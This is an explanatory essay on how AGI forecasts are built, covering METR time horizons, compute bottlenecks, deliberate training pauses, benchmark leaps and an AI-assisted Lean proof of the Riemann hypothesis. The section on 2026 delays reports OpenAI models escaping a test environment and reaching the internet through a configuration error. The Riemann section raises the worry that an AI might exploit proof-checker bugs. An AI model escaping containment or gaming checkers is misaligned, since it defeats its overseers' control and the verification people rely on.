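| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time 5.5 months | Doubling time 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | November 2031 | April 2030 |
| One year | February 2031 | October 2029 |

Lowering the requirement brings the date forward by six to nine months. This change did not follow from METR's data, which measure what AI can do rather than what an automated coder must be able to do. Someone equally impressed by Opus 4.6 could have kept the requirement at three years and concluded only that AI was closer to meeting it.

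Kokotajlo and Lifland don't fully agree on the requirement either. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland explains Kokotajlo's view that an automated coder may not need to do very long tasks at first, as long as it improves fast enough to be ready for each longer task when it comes up. Lifland admits he doesn't fully understand the argument. He thinks their largest difference on the wider question is intuitive, since progress in coding agents makes 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, while those dates feel too early to Lifland.

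### The dispute over the shape of the curve

With Kokotajlo's April inputs, the formula gives October 2029, but his median was mid-2028. One reason is that the formula assumes a constant doubling time, while his model lets the horizon grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

If doublings speed up, the date can move much earlier. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The eleven doublings from one hour to one work-year then take 27 months instead of 44, which moves the date from October 2029 to around mid-2028. But under this assumption, even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon would pass every length, including a million years, before the middle of 2029. If each doubling took 10% more time instead, the horizon would not reach one work-year until spring 2032.

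The early data did not favour a superexponential curve. METR compared several curve shapes on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects curves that level off, because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny differences in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Forecasts of a speed-up have the same problem, because curves that nearly match over the measured years can reach a distant target years apart.

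tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, a series of forum comments, tested the superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025. When GPT-5 appeared that August, the curve called for an 80% horizon of about four hours, but GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. It was more than three doublings behind. That is strong evidence against the scenario's schedule, but weaker evidence against a later speed-up. By early 2026, according to Naam, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours.

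The people who built the original forecast disagreed about it. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored it, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters had. Lifland placed that milestone in 2030, later than the model's result of December 2028, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes he hadn't found.

The AI Futures Project conceded much of the objection in its next update after April. It wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead therefore added two other ways of dating the milestone, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds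 up software engineers' work.

They prefer uplift because they have a clearer idea of the level required. In the simple version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling time was five months and that the required uplift was 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the required uplift were 32, the median figure from the full model, it would take less than four months longer.

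The present uplift is much harder to pin down, as the same calculation with other estimates shows.

| Present uplift | Origin of the figure | Months until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of the METR study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |

METR thought its own figures were too low because engineers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees may well overestimate their gains. The new method therefore replaces a guess about the required horizon with a guess about how much AI helps now, and the plausible answers still span more than two and a half years.

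Forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for more confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own inputs. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

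The update also changed what the dates mean. They now assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they leave out delays from regulation or a company's decision to pause.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast again in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". By "intelligence explosion" he means a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks it is somewhat less likely than not that AI will be able to do all AI research in 2027. He also warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

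### How one model produced several "AGI" dates

The AI Futures Project also forecasts milestones beyond the automated coder. One is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. This is what the project means by AGI. Another is superintelligence, which is further beyond human ability. News reports have used "AGI" for different milestones.

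| Report | Date or change given for "AGI" | Milestone that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 2029 to 2032 | Automated coder, December 2025 version |
| Voss | 2034 | Superintelligence, December 2025 version |
| Smith | About 1.5 years earlier than before | Automated coder, April 2026 version |

Observer (2026) writes that *AI 2027* moved its AGI date to between 2029 and 2032. Those years match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's first medians for the automated coder, which needs to be good only at software. The headline of Voss (2026), *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's AGI date, but the article gives that year for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. By the time the article appeared in October 2026, Kokotajlo had already moved his forecasts to earlier dates twice, in April and in the next update.

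Smith made a similar substitution after the April revision in *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, an article labelled as AI-generated. The headline mentions AGI, but the article describes the automated coder milestone. The size of the change happens to be right for both milestones, because the forecasters also shifted their forecast for top-expert-dominating AI earlier by about a year and a half.

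Much of the difference between the 2029 and 2034 AGI dates in these headlines comes from giving one name to separate milestones in the same forecast. The forecasters also changed their minds somewhat between articles.

### Long software tasks and general work

Even an accurate date for when AI can complete software tasks that take a person a year would not be a date for AGI. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new employee or a freelancer, who knows only what the instructions say about the project. An experienced employee remembers earlier decisions and knows whom to ask, so she may finish the same job much sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Transformer's *Against the METR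 graph* also criticises the tasks as unrealistic.

The horizon can differ enormously even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Depending on the kind of programming and the success rate they chose, a forecaster could therefore say that AI had already passed the one-year requirement or was nowhere near it.

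Naam compares METR's benchmark with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Others had extrapolated horizons from the benchmark that were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

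If horizons on real work and on the benchmark grew at the same rate, the gap between them would only cause a delay. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 20 months when each takes four months. METR has found that horizons in other fields start at different levels but show similar exponential growth, which supports this view. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. However, four months is a short period, and staff may give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

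METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If "several" means three, the easiest and hardest kinds of work are about ten doublings apart. AI would then reach a given horizon on the hardest kind about two and a half years after reaching it on the easiest if horizons double every 89 days, or more than five years after if they double every 196 days. AI would meet a definition of AGI that requires most kinds of work at some point during that gap, and a definition that requires every kind only at the end of it.

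Some work has no trend to extend. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The date formula starts from a present horizon, which a forecaster can't estimate for work at which AI always fails. The wait may still be short, as it was for much of the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index, but she can't calculate it from a doubling time measured on software.

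## How bottlenecks push the date back

Forecasting a date from a trend line means assuming that everything behind the trend will keep growing as before. A bottleneck is a slow input or step that limits overall progress, however fast the rest improves. Shortages of money, electricity or chips would slow the trend. Steps in AI research that AI can't speed up limit how much AI can speed up its own development. An ability that today's systems lack could delay AGI for years even if every measured trend continued. AI companies can also delay on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

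### Money, electricity and chips

Developers have multiplied the computing power behind their models every year, but no company can keep multiplying its spending for long. A company that spent $50 billion on computing this year and tripled that amount annually would be spending $1.35 trillion a year three years from now.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

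horizon = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is the computing power used for training, A is how efficiently the algorithms use it, and F turns the product of the two into a time horizon. E is the computing power used for experiments. β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Under the second equation, A settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, and the horizon rises as a power of A × C, a simple rule follows:

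future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

For example, if computing power has grown fourfold a year and slows to twofold, it doubles every year instead of every six months, so the horizon also takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the rule on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Doubling the computing power raised the horizon by about 37%, and a single slope fitted both families well over a ten-thousandfold range. The evidence is limited because they estimated the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and because the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

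The projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those forecasts, OpenAI's computing power grows at about its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years behind the trend. Delays are longer for harder targets because more of the remaining growth falls in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, delays get longer still, and the one for a one-week horizon at 50% success rises from two years to seven.

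Progress since then has weakened part of this forecast. Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, much earlier than the old seven-month doubling time predicted. Even if the horizon doubled only every 196 days from there, it would reach a work-month in early 2028, around when the slowdown would begin. The slowdown would therefore mainly delay later milestones.

The same reasoning pushes back the dates calculated earlier from Opus 4.6. If growth in computing power halves in February 2028, the 50% horizon's doubling time would rise from 196 days to 392. By then the horizon would have doubled 3.7 times, to about 160 hours. It would need another 3.7 doublings to reach a work-year of 2,000 hours, which would take nearly four years instead of two.

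| Target | 196 days per doubling | The same, slowing in February 2028 | 89 days per doubling | The same, slowing in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month, 50% success | Early 2028 | Early 2028 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| One work-year, 50% success | Early 2030 | Early 2032 | Late 2027 | Late 2027 |
| One work-year, 80% success | End of 2031 | Late 2035 | October 2028 | June 2029 |

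The compute slowdown doubles the time between February 2028 and each milestone forecast after that date. At the slow rate, the slowdown and the stricter success rate together move the work-year horizon from early 2030 to late 2035. At the fast rate, the slowdown delays milestones by at most eight months, because AI passes most of them before it begins.

Electricity and chip supplies may support the growth of training runs a little longer than funding can. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a developer could do a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, which would roughly continue the existing trend until then. Electricity was the tightest limit. Chip production, which depends on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, would allow a run several times larger. Epoch AI researchers Yafah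 Edelman and Anson Ho argued in 2025 that growth would slow anyway, because larger computing clusters take longer to plan and build.

Forecasters can at least anticipate these limits. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends among the inputs with real predictive value, since they follow from the economics of hardware. METR examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks removed from the published version, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential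 RSI in 2027*.

### Steps that AI doesn't speed up

Imagine a research project that takes ten months. Eight go on programming and analysis, and two go on waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the programming and analysis four times as fast, the project takes four months. If AI does them instantly, it still takes two. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

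Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. In the example f is 0.8, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.2, or five.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

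Once AI does its share of the work ten times as fast, making it even faster achieves little compared with extending it to more of the work. The formula also implies a limit on how much AI can shorten the wait for a milestone by speeding up research. If AGI needed ten more years of research at the old pace and f stayed at 0.8, reaching it would take at least two years, however fast AI did its share.

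METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't add up to a faster company.

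Under the formula, both numbers could be true. If s is 12 and research as a whole goes twice as fast, AI is speeding up 55% of the work, and research can't go more than 2.2 times as fast unless AI speeds up a larger share. If employees overestimated and s is 3, AI is speeding up 75% of the work and the limit is 4. If s is 2, AI is speeding up all of the work and there is no limit of this kind. METR's measurement is consistent with all three cases, and it is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

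### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same idea to whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest ones, which they call weak links, limit total output. How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume σ is well below one.

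When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the production function gives the same result as the speed-up formula. If machines produce 100 times as much in 80% of the economy and the rest doesn't change, total output rises 4.8 times. At σ = 1, it rises 100^0.8, or about 40 times, and can keep rising without limit as machines produce more. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists is therefore about the value of σ and how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

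Jones and Tonetti find that American economic history supports the idea of weak links. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their machines had kept improving, 87% of the growth in private business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Productivity growth here means output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks, which corresponds to raising f in the formula.

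Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates the way the computer industry did, growth explodes, but incomes still don't become infinite until around 2060, because growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is a draft with preliminary numbers. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

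Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to a forecast whose fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040. The blogger expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the dispute to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. But economists don't all agree. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can explode despite bottlenecks in a model by Davidson and colleagues if automation advances fast enough.

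These are forecasts of social change, so they can't directly move a date for AGI as a capability. But weak links in AI research also affect that date. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### Do experiments limit AI research?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power as well as labour. If AI supplied a hundred times as much research labour but the computing power for experiments stayed the same, how much faster would research go?

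*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The table compares this formula with Amdahl's law, using the same 55% weight for labour, and with the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which only experiments matter.

| Assumption | Pace of research with 100 times the labour |
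|---|---|
| Only computing power for experiments matters | Unchanged |
| AI speeds up 55% of the work (Amdahl's law) | 2.2 times |
| Labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 | 12.6 times |

METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli replies that experiments also use computing power. Once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power. In his formula, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half when he accounts for the extra computing power.

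If he is right, the acceleration depends on a growing supply of computing power, and a shortage from 2028 would slow the research as well as the training. If labour matters more, AI could keep speeding up research even after the growth in computing power slowed. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a "software-only singularity" begins. When they counted human researchers' labour as well as computing power, they found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that OpenAI's research labour would grow in line with its staff, at 60% a year. AI labour could grow much faster, which would shorten the delays.

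### Abilities that AI still lacks

A forecast based on time horizons assumes that an AI able to complete long enough tasks will also have the other abilities that AGI requires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed this in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent about a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast and found that the models did routine work passably but never got better at it. He argued that they lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job.

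Patel compared the problem to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After every failure, the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel thought AI that could learn office work on the job as easily as a person might arrive around 2032.

Karpathy made a similar case on Patel's podcast that October. He listed several gaps, including continual learning and computer use, and expected them to take about a decade to close. He added, from his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, that reliability improves in a "march of nines", where getting from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%.

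METR's success curve gives a similar result. On the curve through Opus 4.6's two horizons, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, shortens the tasks the model can handle by a factor of about 60 to 70. Making up that loss takes roughly six doublings, or a year and a half at the fast rate and more than three years at the slow one. The curve is unreliable so far from the data, but a forecaster who requires 99% success can extend the same trend and arrive at Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

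If AGI requires several abilities, it can't arrive until AI has all of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do year-long tasks by 2032, and a 50% chance that it will be able to learn on the job by then. The chance of both by 2032 is 25% if the two are independent, and closer to 50% if the same breakthroughs drive both.

The AI systems of 2026 have weakened Patel's argument but not refuted it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, on projects that an agent can complete without remembering earlier ones. Much paid work therefore needs less continual learning than his essay suggests, at least when the client supplies a complete brief. GPT-6 Astra also learned unfamiliar games quickly on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that a model can learn a good deal within a single session.

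Another bottleneck is learning that lasts from one job to the next. In a recent newsletter, thezvi quotes advice that people who set up AI agents should imagine waking up with no memory and ask what information they would need. This is much like writing notes for the next student in Patel's saxophone example. AI's role in research at Anthropic shows a similar limit. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role.

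### Deliberate delay in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September, another model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Training restarted on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

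Anthropic is still delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had postponed it from November until at least January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by then. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models.

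Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic kept launching products during the delay. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company disclosed the delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

These pauses hardly change a forecast for the 2030s. Six weeks is about half a doubling of the time horizon at the fast rate and a fifth of one at the slow rate. A pause at one company also can't delay the first AGI by much more than that company's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay in which he writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months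 ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, even if every American company stopped, Chinese developers would catch up within about a year.

A rule that applies to every new model could have a larger effect, because it changes the rate of progress. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, about one every six weeks. If each model depended entirely on help from the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to eight weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it to between 15 and 19. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using older models during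 the wait.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become. The industry would revise these limits over time, but a limit could rule out a milestone altogether while in force.

The AI Futures Project's latest dates leave all of this out, so a reader who wants to predict what will happen has to add the chance of delay herself. If such a forecast gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2030, and she sees a 25% chance of a worldwide halt that begins before AGI and lasts beyond that date, her own probability is 45%. Anyone who expects companies or governments to slow down should expect a later date, whether or not she thinks they should slow down.

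### Getting around bottlenecks

People who doubt forecasts of delay usually argue that researchers have often found a way around the obstacle. In 2022, Epoch AI researchers projected that developers could run out of high-quality text for training before 2026. Developers have since made heavy use of model-generated text and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In November 2026, METR saw no sign that a lack of data would stop progress at Anthropic within a year.

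Forecasters have also overestimated the bottlenecks in AI research. According to thezvi, the METR team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. Developers may also be able to work around missing abilities. For example, certain settings raised the scores of OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 without giving them lasting memory.

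Researchers' record of getting around obstacles is a reason not to add several years to a forecast for each new one. But the historical trend already includes the benefit of past workarounds, so extending it assumes that researchers will keep finding new ones at the usual rate. A later date is reasonable when an obstacle is harder to get around than earlier ones, or when the effort that produces workarounds is about to grow more slowly. OpenAI's spending plan meets the second condition, since money pays for the experiments through which researchers find workarounds. It is harder to say whether continual learning meets the first, because nobody knows how much of it AGI will need.

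## How sudden advances pull the date forward

AGI forecasts can also turn out too late, because AI sometimes improves faster than the trend a forecaster has extended. In 2026, the best AI score on a new reasoning test rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. How far such an advance should move an AGI date depends on whether it is a one-time jump, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or part of a loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

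### Jumps, slopes and loops

Suppose AI has to double some measure of ability ten more times to reach a milestone, and each doubling takes six months. The milestone is then five years away.

A one-time jump in ability leaves the later rate of progress unchanged. If ability doubles every six months, a new method that quadruples it overnight brings any later milestone forward by one year, however distant it is. A lasting increase in the rate of progress shortens every later doubling, so it saves more time on distant milestones. In a feedback loop, each gain makes the next one come sooner.

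| Months until the milestone | 3 doublings away | 10 doublings away | 20 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 18 | 60 | 120 |
| Jump: ability quadruples once | 6 | 48 | 108 |
| Change of slope: each doubling takes four months | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| Loop: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 16 | 39 | 53 |

The jump matters most for the nearest milestone, where the loop has little effect. At 20 doublings, the loop brings the date forward by more than five years, while the jump still brings it forward by only one.

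These patterns are hard to tell apart early on. A single result above the trend fits all three, and in the loop above, the second doubling is only about 18 days shorter than the first. A steeper slope can also turn out to be temporary, in which case it has the same lasting effect as a jump.

### Leaps on benchmarks

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. (Astra's 99.9% comes from a different harness, so it doesn't belong in this series.)

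FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems, had a similar history. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 and reduced their number from 50 to 43. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so this test can no longer measure progress.

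Percentage scores can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a test's tasks are all equally hard, and each model in a series has four times the ability of the last. On a success curve like METR's, with a k of 2, five successive models would score 0.4%, 6%, 50%, 94% and 99.6%. Ability grows at a constant rate, but the score rises 88 points over two releases and hardly moves before or after them.

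In a 2020 study, AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in several dozen technological trends and measured each leap by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. It found ten that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. On average, a trend had about one such leap per thousand years. The rate for ordinary technologies is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends on the suspicion that they contained a leap.

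At that rate, a given AI test has about a 1% chance of showing such a leap in a decade. But there are many AI tests, and with a hundred independent ones, the chance of a leap on at least one would be about 63%. Someone who follows all the tests and reports the most dramatic result will therefore find leaps much more often than someone who chose one test in advance.

The comparison with history has limits. A century's worth of progress is a very high threshold, since a leap worth even three years would matter to an AGI forecaster. The study's method also can't be used on ARC-AGI-3, because a new test has no earlier trend to depart from.

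### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes one complex number and returns another. The function equals zero at every negative even integer. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number.

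In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised a known lower bound on a related question about the zeros of the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic said it didn't expect the model's techniques to lead to a proof. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

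Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called a kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel follows fixed rules and works nothing like a language model, so using it to check a proof found with AI is less circular than it sounds.

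The day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) covers four ways the claim could have failed.

| Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The Lean version of the hypothesis is wrong | The proof uses Mathlib's existing version, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
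| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical |
| A step is invalid, or a checker has a bug | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

Sutherland (2026) describes his own checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 parts of the library compiled, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two older checkers couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions, but a newer version of one of them accepted it. The library also proves the corresponding statement for the larger family of Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every function that "generalized Riemann hypothesis"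 can cover.

Some of these checks were still running on the evening of the release. Inc. Russia reports that Sutherland had finished by 27 November and that all the main checks succeeded. He ran them with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had helped find the proof. This connection matters little, because the proof checkers produced the verdicts and other people repeated the work, including Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

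It was reasonable to worry about a bug in the checkers. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had never seen an AI agent try this without being told to. Still, he wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

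The evidence that the theorem is true is therefore very strong. Official recognition will take longer. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute will pay its $1 million prize only after a solution has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

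For an AGI forecast, how much of the work Claude did matters more than whether the proof is correct, and a proof checker can't establish Claude's share. Alpöge says he chose the approach, worked with Claude for about six weeks, and fell far behind it near the end. He doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. Claude plausibly contributed a lot, but outsiders can't tell how far it would have got without an expert choosing the approach.

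Human mathematicians may also have been close to a proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. A 900-page draft became public within hours of Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, the hypothesis was easier to prove in 2026 than almost anyone believed, and Alpöge's proof is weaker evidence of a leap in AI.

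### The other results of November

The Riemann proof was one of several announcements that month, and the others have been checked to different degrees. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of a 1979 conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations. Both had checked their proofs in Lean. But according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statements match the conjecture. For that step, the Riemann proof could rely on a definition that people had vetted beforehand.

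Results in physics are harder to verify. The physicist Nathaniel Craig used Astra to work on the old problem of defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points. He calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist who also works at OpenAI, used about 400 million tokens of Astra's text to develop a quantum theory of gravity. VentureBeat describes his paper as unverified and contested. Counting every announcement in November as an equal advance would overstate what AI had achieved.

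### Forecasts that AI overtook

Mathematical milestones provide a rare chance to compare forecasts with outcomes. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

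The Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, are much harder. Understanding AI reports two recent forecasts about them, one by the institute's superforecasters and one by the mathematician Terence Tao.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
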